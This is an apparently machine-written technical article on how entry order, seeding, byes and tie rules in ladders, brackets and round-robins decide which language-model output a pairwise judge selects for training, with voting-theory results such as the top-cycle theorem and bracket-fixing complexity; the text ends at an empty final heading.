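# How candidate order and tie rules affect which AI outputs sequential pairwise comparisons select for training

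## How a series of comparisons picks a training target

Sequential pairwise comparison is a way of choosing the best of several items by comparing two at a time and carrying the winner forward. Knockout sports tournaments and parliamentary votes on amendments work this way. AI developers use it to choose among a language model's outputs. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time it runs, so a developer can easily collect eight or sixty-four answers, called candidates, and keep one. This is usually called best-of-n sampling. A judge, which can be a person, a panel or another AI model, looks at two candidates and reports which is better. Each comparison is called a match.

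The winner of the last comparison may be shown to a user or used in training as an example of what the model should write. If arranging the comparisons differently would have produced a different winner, then what the model learns depends partly on the arrangement.

### Why judges compare instead of scoring

A judge could instead mark each candidate separately and keep the one with the highest mark. This takes only n judgments, and order can matter only among candidates with equal marks. Developers use comparisons anyway because marks are hard to give well. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment at the NeurIPS 2021 conference in which experts with the same rubric gave the same paper quite different scores. Guan and Du (2026) observe in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* that optometrists ask patients which of two lenses is clearer rather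 than asking them to name their prescription. In an influential early test, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips a second or two long. In some domains people found comparing easier than scoring, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they wanted.

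AI judges show a similar pattern. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers both separately and side by side. When GPT-5 marked each answer alone from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, largely because it used only about twenty distinct marks. When it saw both answers together and could still declare a tie, it did so in 3.9% of cases. Landesberg also measured "recovery", the share of the gap between random and perfect picking that the judge closes, which rose from 21.1% with separate marks to 61.2% with direct comparison. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one, and the gain did not carry over to every test with four candidates. On the pairs where the marks tied but the reference labels had a preference,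 direct comparison nearly always gave a verdict and was right 78.5% of the time. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that two different judges also agree more when they compare answers directly, with agreement of .877, against .746 for preferences inferred from separate scores.

A judge can pick a winner even when it has little evidence that one answer is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners when they had to choose, and often picked a different one when the comparison was repeated. Comparison seems to reveal real differences that a coarse scale hides, but also to produce verdicts where there is little difference to find. A knockout procedure treats both kinds of verdict alike, because a candidate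 advances whether it wins narrowly or clearly.

### What developers do with the winner

The simplest use of the winning text is imitation, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a line of work that does this so that the model will produce in one attempt what would otherwise require generating N outputs and selecting one.

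A winner can also become the chosen output in a preference pair, a training example made of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. Pukdee and colleagues distinguish two common methods for picking the rejected output, which take either a random loser or the worst candidate of the set. Their mathematical results assume an oracle that always identifies the best of the N candidates, whereas a real pipeline uses a fallible judge and some schedule of matches.

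Preference pairs often serve to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number for quality. The link between the numbers and the pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If candidate A has score s(A) and candidate B has score s(B), then

```
P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))]
             = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))]
```

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each candidate a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the data, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected). The formula implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this underestimated human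 error, so they also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself instead of using a separate reward model. An output's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen earlier copy, multiplied by a constant. Lowering the same loss makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one.

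The remaining use of comparisons is to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a number for each and shifts towards whatever earned more. The number can come from a reward model or directly from the comparisons. For tasks with no checkable answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training the language model of that name with a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), the judge compares a model's outputs with one another, and the Elo rating system used in chess converts the wins and losses into rewards. Comparing more than two outputs at once may add little, since *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that the benefit of extra judgments mostly levelled off at pairs, except on hard prompts.

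### Ladder, bracket and round-robin

With more than two candidates, someone has to decide who meets whom. Three formats cover most practice.

In a ladder, also known as king of the hill, the first two candidates meet, the winner meets the third, the winner of that match meets the fourth, and so on until the list runs out. The candidate currently on top is the incumbent and the one just entering is the challenger. Voting theorists know this format as the amendment procedure. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, set out a version in an appendix on best-of-N selection. In the terms used here it runs as follows:

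```
Input:  a prompt Q and candidates A[1], ..., A[N], in random order
        judge(Q, first, second), which returns 1 or 2

incumbent ← A[1]
for i = 2 to N:
    challenger ← A[i]
    if judge(Q, incumbent, challenger) = 2:
        incumbent ← challenger
return incumbent
```

The developer shuffles the candidates once, before the loop starts. In each comparison, the incumbent always appears first in the judge's input and the challenger second. This judge cannot declare a tie. If a judge can, the procedure also needs a tie rule to decide which answer advances when the judge gives no preference or contradictory verdicts. Srivastava and colleagues used the ladder to test judges on up to 32 answers per prompt, not to build a training set, but the selection step would be the same in either case. An earlier paper, *LLM-Blender* (2023), describes the procedure as a single run of bubble sort, a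 textbook sorting algorithm, with the candidates also shuffled first. There it was the option that needed fewer comparisons, while the default method used the whole set because that performed best.

A bracket is a single-elimination tournament, as in tennis. Candidates pair off, losers drop out, and winners pair off again until one remains. *Reward Reasoning Model* draws the pairs at random in each round. When the number of candidates is odd, *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) advances one without a match. PairJudge, which Liu and colleagues built for mathematics problems, groups the candidates by final answer and pairs only those whose answers differ. If its judge finds both solutions wrong, both drop out.

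PairJudge is also an example of training on match records as well as on the winner. To make data for their judge, Liu and colleagues ran 343,000 brackets, with 24 candidate solutions to each problem, and logged 2.2 million matches. That is between six and seven matches per bracket, compared with 23 in an ordinary one, because some matches eliminate both solutions and play stops once all remaining solutions share an answer. They kept the matches in which both solutions had been judged correctly and, after a format check, had 432,000 training examples.

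In a round-robin, the judge compares every candidate with every other. The usual scoring gives one point per win and selects the candidate with the most points. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) contains a short proof that supports this rule. Suppose some candidates are acceptable and B are not, and the judge correctly decides every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable candidate. Each acceptable candidate then has at least B points. An unacceptable candidate can beat only other unacceptable candidates, so it has at most B − 1. The candidate with the most points must therefore be acceptable, however the judge decides the remaining comparisons.

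A round-robin has the drawback of needing n(n − 1)/2 matches for n candidates. A ladder or an ordinary bracket needs n − 1, because each match removes exactly one candidate and all but one must be removed.

| Format | Matches for n candidates | Matches for 8 | Stages that must follow one another, for 8 | Matches the winner plays, for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | n − 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 to 7 |
| Bracket | n − 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
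| Round-robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 1 | 7 |

For 64 candidates, a tournament tree needs 63 matches and a full set of comparisons needs 2,016, which is why *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) prefers the tree. As the last column shows, only in the ladder does the number of wins a candidate needs depend on when it enters. With eight candidates, the first to enter must win seven times and the last only once.

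### The head-to-head record

If a judge compares every pair of candidates and always gives the same verdict on the same pair, the full list of results is the head-to-head record. (Voting theorists call this list a "tournament", though it is not a schedule of matches.) With eight candidates, the record has 28 results. A round-robin uses all 28, while a ladder or a bracket uses only seven, and the order of play determines which seven.

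Sometimes the 21 missing comparisons make no difference. A candidate that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. If the judge is consistent and never undecided, this candidate never loses a comparison, so it wins a ladder from any starting place, wins any bracket, and tops the round-robin. Order then doesn't affect which candidate wins.

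There may be no Condorcet winner (a candidate that beats every other candidate), because wins can form a cycle. For example, A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. We can then look at the top cycle, the smallest group of candidates whose members all beat every candidate outside the group. If A, B and C also each beat D, the top cycle is A, B and C. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle.

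Real judges are less consistent than this, and one loss eliminates a candidate from a knockout. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem whose correct answer is 254. Six AI models supplied solutions, and the only correct one lost in the second round of a bracket to a solution that gave 128. A method that combined comparisons across all the solutions with separate scores picked 254. Guan and Du acknowledge that a strong candidate may lose early to a difficult opponent, but report that this was rarely a problem in their brackets of eight.

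### Three candidates and a loop

The smallest ladder in which order alone determines the winner has three candidates, with a judge that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Swapping the first two candidates doesn't change the result, so there are three orders to try.

| First match | Its winner | Last to enter | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
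| C against A | C | B | B |

The last candidate to enter always wins, because whichever two meet first, the third beats the winner of that match. In a three-candidate bracket, the candidate that sits out the first round wins for the same reason.

In the top row, the judge prefers A to B and C to A, which looks like a ranking of C, then A, then B. The match that would contradict this ranking and reveal the loop, B against C, never takes place. In a round-robin, each candidate would have one win, leaving no winner to select. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent the loop because it gives each candidate a single score, and C cannot score above A, A above B and B above C. Its best fit to the three results gives all three candidates the same score. A reward model trained on the full record would therefore learn no preference among them, while one trained on a ladder's results would learn to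 favour one candidate.

The harm depends on how the order is set. If the developer shuffles the outputs, each of the three wins a third of the time, and over many prompts the effect is noise. If one model's outputs always enter last, perhaps because of how a file is sorted, they win every such loop, biasing the training data towards that model.

### Entry order, seeding and display slot

"Order" can mean three things in these procedures, and a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged. Entry order, which voting theory calls the agenda, is the sequence in which candidates join a ladder. Seeding is the placement of candidates in a bracket, which determines who can meet whom and in which round. Display slot is whether the judge reads a candidate first or second in a single match. A round-robin has no meaningful entry order or seeding, since every candidate meets every other, but it still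 has display slots.

Display slot matters because many AI judges have a slot bias, a tendency to favour the first output shown, or the second, regardless of content. A developer can counter this bias, but not the effects of seeding, by asking about each pair twice with the positions swapped. This doubles the seven calls of a ladder or bracket to 14 and the 28 of a round-robin to 56. Guan and Du keep a verdict only if it is the same both times, and otherwise choose at random. Sandan and colleagues average the scores from the two presentations.

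The ladder of Srivastava and colleagues has the opposite gap, because it shuffles the order in which candidates enter but always puts the incumbent in the first slot. A judge that leans towards the first slot therefore favours incumbents, and one that leans towards the second favours challengers. Shuffling randomizes which candidates benefit from this bias but doesn't remove it.

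## What entry order can decide in a ladder

Slot bias and other faults in the judge can hide the effect of entry order itself. Suppose for now that the judge never declares a tie, never makes a mistake, and always gives the same verdict on the same two candidates. The result of every pairing is then fixed before the ladder starts, so only entry order can change the winner.

Such a judge can still produce cycles. A panel that decides by majority may do so even if every member has a consistent ranking, as an example below shows. The members vote sincerely here, meaning that each votes for whichever of the two candidates they like better. (Voters who know the order in advance can sometimes gain by voting against their own preference, and the results then change.)

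People have long known that order can matter. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) cites a letter that Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105. Voting theorists have since worked out exactly which candidates the order can help.

### When order makes no difference

A Condorcet winner never loses a match, so it wins a ladder in every order. No other candidate does, because a candidate that enters first must beat all the others to win. As Yang (2023) notes in *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule*, the first to enter therefore wins if and only if it is the Condorcet winner. The same is true of the second to enter, since the first two play each other. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, define a Condorcet winner as a candidate that wins whatever the agenda.

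Other ways of taking candidates in sequence can reject a candidate that beats every other one head to head. Many European parliaments use the successive procedure, which takes up options one at a time and accepts the first that a majority prefers to all those still to come. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three voters, whose rankings from best to worst are *a b c*, *b a c* and *c a b*. Option *a* beats each of the others by two votes to one, so a ladder would pick it in any order. But if *a* comes up first in the successive procedure, it drops out because only one voter prefers it to both rivals, and *b* then beats *c*.

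### The top-cycle theorem

Without a Condorcet winner, entry order affects which candidate wins a ladder. Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, showed that a candidate can win in some order if and only if it belongs to the top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it.

One proof of this uses chains of wins. Candidate x has a chain to y if x beats y, or if x beats a candidate that beats y, and so on through any number of steps.

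**The winner of a ladder has a chain of wins to every other candidate.** Fujii, Oh and Sakaue (2026) prove this in *Stay or Switch?* by following the ladder match by match. After the first match, the incumbent has beaten the only other candidate that has entered. Suppose the incumbent has chains to every other candidate that has entered when a new challenger arrives. If the incumbent wins, it keeps its chains and adds a direct win over the challenger. If the challenger wins, it has a direct win over the old incumbent and, through it, chains to all the rest. Either way, the winner has chains to every other candidate that has entered, and by the last match all candidates have entered.

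**Candidates outside the top cycle lack such chains and therefore cannot win.** They can beat only one another, so a chain of wins that starts outside the top cycle never reaches a candidate inside it.

**Members of the top cycle have chains to everyone.** Take a member x of the top cycle, and let R be the group containing x and every candidate that x has a chain to. Nobody in R beats anybody outside R, since that would extend a chain to the outsider. Any candidates outside R therefore beat everyone in R, so they form a group whose members beat everyone outside it. Dey (2018) notes in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* that groups of this kind always nest one inside another. If each of two groups had a member that the other lacked, those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible. The top cycle is the smallest such group, so it would lie entirely outside R. But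 x is in both the top cycle and R, so R must contain every candidate.

**Any candidate x with a chain of wins to every other candidate wins in some entry order.** The distance to a candidate is the number of wins in the shortest chain from x to it. In one order that works, the other candidates enter from farthest to nearest, and x enters last. After the farthest group has entered, the incumbent is at the greatest distance. When the incumbent is at distance k + 1 and the group at distance k is about to enter, the shortest chain from x to the incumbent includes a member of that group that beats the incumbent directly. That member takes over when it enters, unless another member of the group already has. The incumbent's distance therefore falls by one with each group until it reaches 1, and then x enters and beats the incumbent.

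Bredereck and colleagues build the order differently, using the theorem that all members of a tournament's top cycle can be arranged in a single loop where each beats the next. If the members enter in reverse order, ending with x, each new one beats the one before, so x wins. Candidates outside the top cycle can enter at any point without affecting the result.

A top cycle never has exactly two members, because one would beat the other and form a smaller group on its own. So when there is no Condorcet winner, at least three candidates can win. With 64 candidates, the top cycle may then contain as few as three or as many as all 64.

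When human voters rank the options, usually only one option can win a ladder, whatever the entry order. Bredereck and colleagues examined 135 sets of real rankings, each from an odd number of voters. In the 108 sets with three or four options, no entry order could have changed the winner. In the other 27, which had between 7 and 242 options, an average of 3.5% of the losing options could have won in a different order. These results are weak evidence about AI judges because they come from majorities of at least five people, and sometimes of thousands.

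### Four candidates in 24 orders

Suppose that a panel of three voters judges four outputs. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

```
Voter 1:  a  b  d  c
Voter 2:  b  d  c  a
Voter 3:  c  a  b  d
```

Majority voting then gives this head-to-head record:

| Match | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | 2–1 |
| a against c | c | 2–1 |
| a against d | a | 2–1 |
| b against c | b | 2–1 |
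| b against d | b | 3–0 |
| c against d | d | 2–1 |

Candidate a beats b, b beats d, d beats c and c beats a. Every candidate therefore loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner. This loop also puts all four candidates in the top cycle, so each can win under some entry order.

Suppose they enter in the order b, a, c, d. Then a beats b, c beats a, and d beats c. The winner is d, although all three voters rank it below b. The panel never compared b and d, because b had already lost to a when d entered. Economists call d Pareto-dominated, meaning that another option is better for at least one voter and worse for none. This happens even though each voter has a consistent ranking and the panel decides every match correctly.

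This order follows the method in the proof. Candidate d beats c directly, reaches a in two steps through c, and reaches b in three. So b, the farthest from d, enters first, followed by a, c and d.

Four candidates can enter in 24 orders. The table shows how many each candidate wins, according to where it enters.

| Candidate | Wins when first or second (of 12) | Wins when third (of 6) | Wins when last (of 6) | All wins (of 24) |
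|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

To check the count, sort the orders by who enters last:

- If a is last, the others are b, c and d. Since b beats both c and d, it is always the incumbent when a arrives, and a beats it. So a wins all six orders.
- If c is last, a has beaten b and d, and c beats a. So c wins all six.
- If b is last, the others form a loop, and whichever of them entered third is the incumbent. Only a can beat b, so a wins two orders and b wins four.
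- If d is last, the others again form a loop. Candidate d can beat only c, so it wins the two orders in which c entered third. The other four go to a and b, two each.

Shuffling the candidates therefore gives them unequal chances of winning. Candidate a wins in 10 of the 24 possible orders, and d wins in 2. These chances don't depend only on how many opponents a candidate can beat. Both a and b beat two others, but a wins more often, and b wins no more often than c, which beats only one.

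### The advantage of entering late

In the example, the last candidate to enter wins in 18 of the 24 orders, and the first two never win. Duncan Black, a founder of modern voting theory, stated the general rule that "the later any motion enters the voting, the greater its chance of adoption." *A precise restatement and extension of Black's theorem on voting orders* (Niemi and Gretlein, 1985) formalizes and proves this rule.

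Entering later never hurts a candidate, as long as the others keep their order. Suppose that x enters just before y, when the incumbent is w. To win the ladder, x must beat w, y and every later candidate. If x and y trade places, x has to beat only the winner of the match between w and y before facing the rest. So if x could win from the earlier place, it can still win from the later one, but the reverse need not be true.

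Entering late doesn't help a candidate outside the top cycle, and a Condorcet winner wins from any position. For the remaining candidates, the benefit depends on the order in which the others enter. In the example, entering last guarantees that a or c wins, but d wins from that position in only two of the six possible orders.

An organiser who sets the order to favour a particular candidate therefore need not put it last. Niemi and Gretlein find that when the majority's preferences are known and there is no Condorcet winner, the best order does not always end with the organiser's favourite. If the favourite is outside the top cycle, for instance, the organiser does better to arrange a win for the candidate they most prefer inside it. When the majority's preferences are unknown, the organiser does best to enter the candidates from least to most preferred.

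Robin Farquharson's 1969 analysis of the effect covered only three options, as *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) notes, and later work covered lists of any length. In *An extension of Black's theorem on voting orders to the successive procedure*, Niemi and Rasch (1987) showed that the advantage also exists in the successive procedure if the theorem is restated in terms of individual rather than majority preferences.

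Parliaments can use late entry as a safeguard. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains that the status quo normally enters last in Anglo-American procedure, so the final result is either the status quo or something that beats it directly. A ladder of AI outputs would have the same property if an existing reference answer entered last. The ladder could then not select an output that the judge likes less than the reference, whatever happened in earlier matches.

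### Checking whether order mattered

A single ladder doesn't show whether a different order would have produced a different winner. With the order b, a, c, d, the three results fit the ranking d, c, a, b, even though every voter prefers b to d.

The developer can check whether order affected the result by comparing the final winner with every candidate it hasn't faced. If it beats them all, it is a Condorcet winner and would have won in any order. If it loses to any of them, there is no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner would have won the ladder. Some other order would then have produced a different result. In the example, this check would take one extra comparison, between d and b.

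With eight candidates, the check adds at most six matches to the ladder's seven, for a total of at most 13. A more efficient schedule needs at most 11. Dey cites a proof that finding a Condorcet winner among n candidates, or establishing that there is none, takes 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 comparisons in the worst case. Finding the whole top cycle, which contains every candidate that could have won, takes more. Dey shows that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of n, as it does in a round-robin, but that fewer are needed if the top cycle is known to be small.

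### Splitting the candidates into groups

A developer might hope to remove the influence of order by choosing a better rule. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied the property that such a rule would need. Path independence requires that splitting the candidates into groups must not change the choice. If C(S) stands for what a rule chooses from a set S, then for any two sets S and T

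```
C(S ∪ T) = C( C(S) ∪ C(T) )
```

Choosing from all the candidates at once must give the same result as splitting them into groups, choosing a winner from each, and then choosing among those winners. This requirement matters if a developer divides 64 candidates among several computers, finds a winner on each, and then compares the winners.

If each candidate is marked separately and no marks tie, picking the highest mark meets the requirement, because the best of the group winners is always the best overall. Pairwise verdicts may not meet it. In the example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If a and b form one group and c the other, a wins its group and then loses to c, so c is selected. If b and c form one group and a the other, b wins its group and then loses to a, so a is selected.

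The trouble isn't peculiar to the ladder. Take any rule that always picks a single winner, and suppose that it picks x over y and y over z. Now apply it to all three candidates:

1. Split them into {x} and {y, z}. The group winners are x and y, so the final choice is x.
2. Split them into {x, y} and {z}. The group winners are x and z, so the final choice is whatever the rule picks from those two.

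Suppose a rule always picks one winner, and it picks x over y and y over z. Path independence requires it to pick the same winner from all three whichever pair is compared first. Starting with y and z makes x the winner, so the rule must also pick x over z. Its choices between pairs therefore form a ranking, which can't contain a cycle. If the judge's verdicts contain a cycle, the rule must contradict at least one of them.

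If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the results give no reason to prefer any of the three, so something else has to decide the winner. Yang observes that sequential rules always produce a single winner because the agenda (the order in which candidates enter) treats candidates unequally.

A newer sequential rule has the same problem. Horan and Sprumont proposed it in 2022 after finding that the usual sequential rules fail several basic requirements. As Yang describes it, the two-stage majoritarian rule first shortlists the candidates that don't lose to anyone earlier in the order, then picks the last candidate on the shortlist. In the order b, a, c, d, it shortlists b and a and picks a, whereas the ladder picks d. In the order c, d, a, b, it shortlists c and d and picks d, whereas the ladder picks a. The rule changes which orders favour d, the candidate that everyone ranks below b, but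 some orders still do.

### McKelvey's theorem

In the four-candidate example, every candidate could win. A well-known theorem seems to suggest that this is normal. It concerns majority voting on options that differ along two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend on schools and how much on roads, where each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that, unless some point is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other, with each new point beating the one before it. Whoever controls the agenda can therefore reach any point by choosing the votes, including a point that every voter likes less than the starting one.

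*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result from preferences measured by distance to any preferences that a continuous function can represent, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. In general, virtually all points then belong to a single cycle, and exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions.

The condition that no point is unbeaten is usually met. Feld and colleagues explain this with median lines, which have no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. With distance-based preferences and an odd number of voters in two dimensions, an unbeaten point exists only if every median line passes through it, which requires an unlikely degree of symmetry. Unbeaten points are not so rare with an even number of voters in two dimensions, but Tovey proved that the probability of having no unbeaten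 point quickly approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

A small case shows how the voters can end up so far from where they began. Put three voters' ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and start with an option at (0.3, 0.3). Draw the line through two of the ideal points and find the option's mirror image on the other side. The image is exactly as far from those two voters as the option is. A new option just short of the image is slightly closer to both, so it wins by two votes to one. Repeating this step with different pairs of voters gives the following sequence:

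| Vote | New option, just short of | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.7) | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.7) | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | (1.7, 0.3) | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | (−1.7, 0.3) | 1 and 3 |

The starting option is about 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 away from the three voters' ideal points. The option that wins the fourth vote is about 1.7, 2.7 and 1.8 away, so all three voters are worse off.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a ladder with a short list of outputs, because it assumes the organiser can invent new options along the way. Without the first three new options in the table, the fourth would have to face the starting option directly and would lose unanimously. A ladder has only the candidates that the model wrote. Its possible winners are the top cycle of that list, which may be a single candidate even if the whole space contains no unbeaten point.

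Feld and colleagues point out that the organiser's power also depends on the organiser knowing every voter's preferences, and on voters noticing and acting on tiny differences like those in the table, where each majority gains almost nothing from its vote. The theorem also doesn't specify how many votes are needed. Feld and colleagues find that moving away from the centre of opinion typically takes an impractically long agenda, or one that swings wildly back and forth across the space.

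They measure the difficulty with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A smaller yolk means that moving the winner outwards takes more votes. Their geometry implies that each vote can increase the winner's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the three-voter case the radius is about 0.29, so each vote can add at most 0.59. A ladder of eight candidates has only seven votes.

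## What seeding can decide in a bracket

In a ladder, a candidate that can beat only one other may win if it enters last. In a balanced bracket of 2^k candidates, everyone starts in the first round and each round halves the field, so the winner must beat k different opponents, which is three with eight candidates and six with 64. Pini and colleagues note that agendas without this balance can let a candidate win that beats only a few others.

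Suppose again that the judge is consistent and never undecided, so that only the seeding can change the winner.

### Three brackets for four candidates

In the earlier example with three voters, a beats b and d, b beats c and d, c beats a, and d beats c. Four candidates can form only three different brackets.

| First-round matches | Finalists | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| a against b, c against d | a and d | a |
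| a against c, b against d | c and b | b |
| a against d, b against c | a and b | a |

Candidates c and d can't win any of these brackets, because each beats only one other candidate and a champion needs two wins. Either could win a ladder, including d, which all three voters rank below b.

That protection can disappear when there are more candidates. A language model that answers the same prompt eight times may write several answers that are nearly identical. Suppose it writes a, b, d and five versions of c, and that each voter ranks the five versions next to one another, in the same order. Candidate d now beats five others, and this bracket makes it champion:

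```
Round 1:   a beats b,   c1 beats c2     |   d beats c3,   c4 beats c5
Round 2:   c1 beats a                   |   d beats c4
Final:     d beats c1
```

Eight candidates can form 315 different brackets. Here b wins 255 of them, d wins 30, and a version of c wins the other 30. Candidate a, which won two of the three brackets above, can't win any of them, because it beats only b and d and now needs three wins. Adding near-copies of one answer can therefore change which other answers can win.

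As in a ladder, only a Condorcet winner is sure to win whatever the seeding. Pini and colleagues point out that the organiser can give any other candidate a first opponent that beats it. A developer can therefore run the same check as for a ladder to find out whether seeding mattered. With eight candidates, the check adds at most four matches, bringing the total to at most 11, compared with 13 for a ladder.

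### Byes

When the number of candidates is not a power of two, some of them must skip a round (a bye). *On Tournament Design* (Fried, 2024) proves this by treating every match as a coin flip. A candidate that needs m wins then has a 1/2^m chance of winning the bracket, and the candidates' chances must add up to 1. If all n candidates need m wins, then n/2^m = 1, so n = 2^m.

A candidate with a bye needs one fewer win, which doubles its chance of winning the bracket if every comparison is a coin flip. Fried gives the example of a 2023 American college basketball tournament in which two teams needed two wins for the title and four others needed five. If all teams had been evenly matched, each of the two favoured teams would have had a 1 in 4 chance of winning, and each of the four others 1 in 32. The organisers intended this as a reward for the regular season.

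*Tournament design* (2024), a review of competition formats, describes the ladder as the most unbalanced kind of knockout and calls its shape a "caterpillar". In a ladder of eight candidates where each comparison is a coin flip, the last candidate to enter wins half the time, and each of the first two wins one time in 128.

Software can give candidates byes by accident. In Guan and Du's experiments with different numbers of candidates, the last candidate gets a first-round bye if the number isn't a power of two. If a program keeps that candidate at the end of the list, it may skip later rounds too. With nine candidates, the field shrinks to five, then three, then two, and the ninth candidate plays only in the final. If every comparison were a coin flip, that candidate would have a 1 in 2 chance of winning the bracket, and each of the others would have a 1 in 16 chance. Drawing the bye at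 random keeps it from always going to the same model's outputs, and generating eight or 16 candidates avoids byes.

### Which candidates can win

Every bracket champion belongs to the top cycle, since it has a chain of wins to everyone else. But the example shows that some members of the top cycle can't win any bracket. Virginia Vassilevska Williams gave an exact condition, which is that a candidate can win if and only if the head-to-head record contains a tree of wins with the right shape and that candidate at its root. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this condition.

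To win an eight-candidate bracket, a candidate must beat three others. Its first opponent need not have beaten anyone, its second must have beaten one candidate, and its third must have beaten two, one of which had already beaten another. Each candidate must appear in the bracket exactly once, so a chain of at most three wins connects the champion to every other candidate. With n candidates, these chains have at most log₂ n wins, while chains in a ladder can have as many as n − 1.

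Finding such a tree can be difficult, so theorists have looked for conditions that are easier to check. Most of them involve kings. A king is a candidate that, for each rival, either beats it or beats someone who does. In the four-candidate example, a, b and c are kings, while d needs a chain of three wins to reach b. But c can't win a bracket, so being a king is not enough. Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015), in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, list several additions that are. With n a power of two, a king can win under some seeding if any one of these holds:

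- It beats at least n/2 candidates.
- Every candidate that beats it loses to at least log₂ n of the candidates it beats. This makes it a "superking".
- It beats m candidates, and fewer than m of those that beat it have more than m wins themselves.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a king can win if the candidates that beat it can be divided into groups that each meet a suitable condition. Their proofs build the bracket round by round. In each round, the organiser gives the king an opponent it can defeat and uses other candidates that the king beats to knock out candidates that would beat the king. The organiser chooses the pairings so that the same condition holds among the survivors, and repeats the step until only the king is left.

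The candidate with the most wins in a round-robin always qualifies. The average number of wins is (n − 1)/2, so when n is even the leader has at least n/2. The leader is also a king, because any rival that beat both the leader and everyone the leader beats would have more wins. Some seeding therefore always lets the leader win the bracket, though a random draw may not produce it. According to *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022), the first two conditions no longer guarantee that a winning seeding exists if the organiser must keep top-ranked candidates apart in the early rounds.

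### The bracket-fixing problem

A computer can quickly find every candidate that could win a ladder, because these are the members of the top cycle. Deciding whether some seeding lets a given candidate win a bracket is much harder. *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the complexity of this problem was open for several years until Aziz and colleagues proved in 2014 that it is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and the best general algorithms for this one take time roughly proportional to 2^n for n candidates.

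2^n is 256 for eight candidates and 65,536 for 16, so a computer can easily settle these cases. But for 64 candidates, it is about 18 billion billion.

Wang and colleagues show that the problem stays manageable when few candidates beat the favourite, or when the favourite beats few. In the second case, a favourite that beats only w others can win at most w rounds, so no seeding makes it win if there are more than 2^w candidates. Otherwise, the whole problem is small enough to search. A favourite that belongs to no cycle can win only if nobody beats it, which is easy to check, but Liu, Peng and colleagues prove that the problem is already hard when removing a single result would take the favourite out of every cycle.

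Computational hardness gives a developer little protection against a rigged bracket, because it concerns the worst case, and Kim and colleagues' methods find a winning seeding quickly whenever their conditions hold. A more practical obstacle is that the organiser must know or predict the results in advance. Anyone who has already collected all 28 results for eight candidates could pick the round-robin winner without running a bracket.

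### Random head-to-head records

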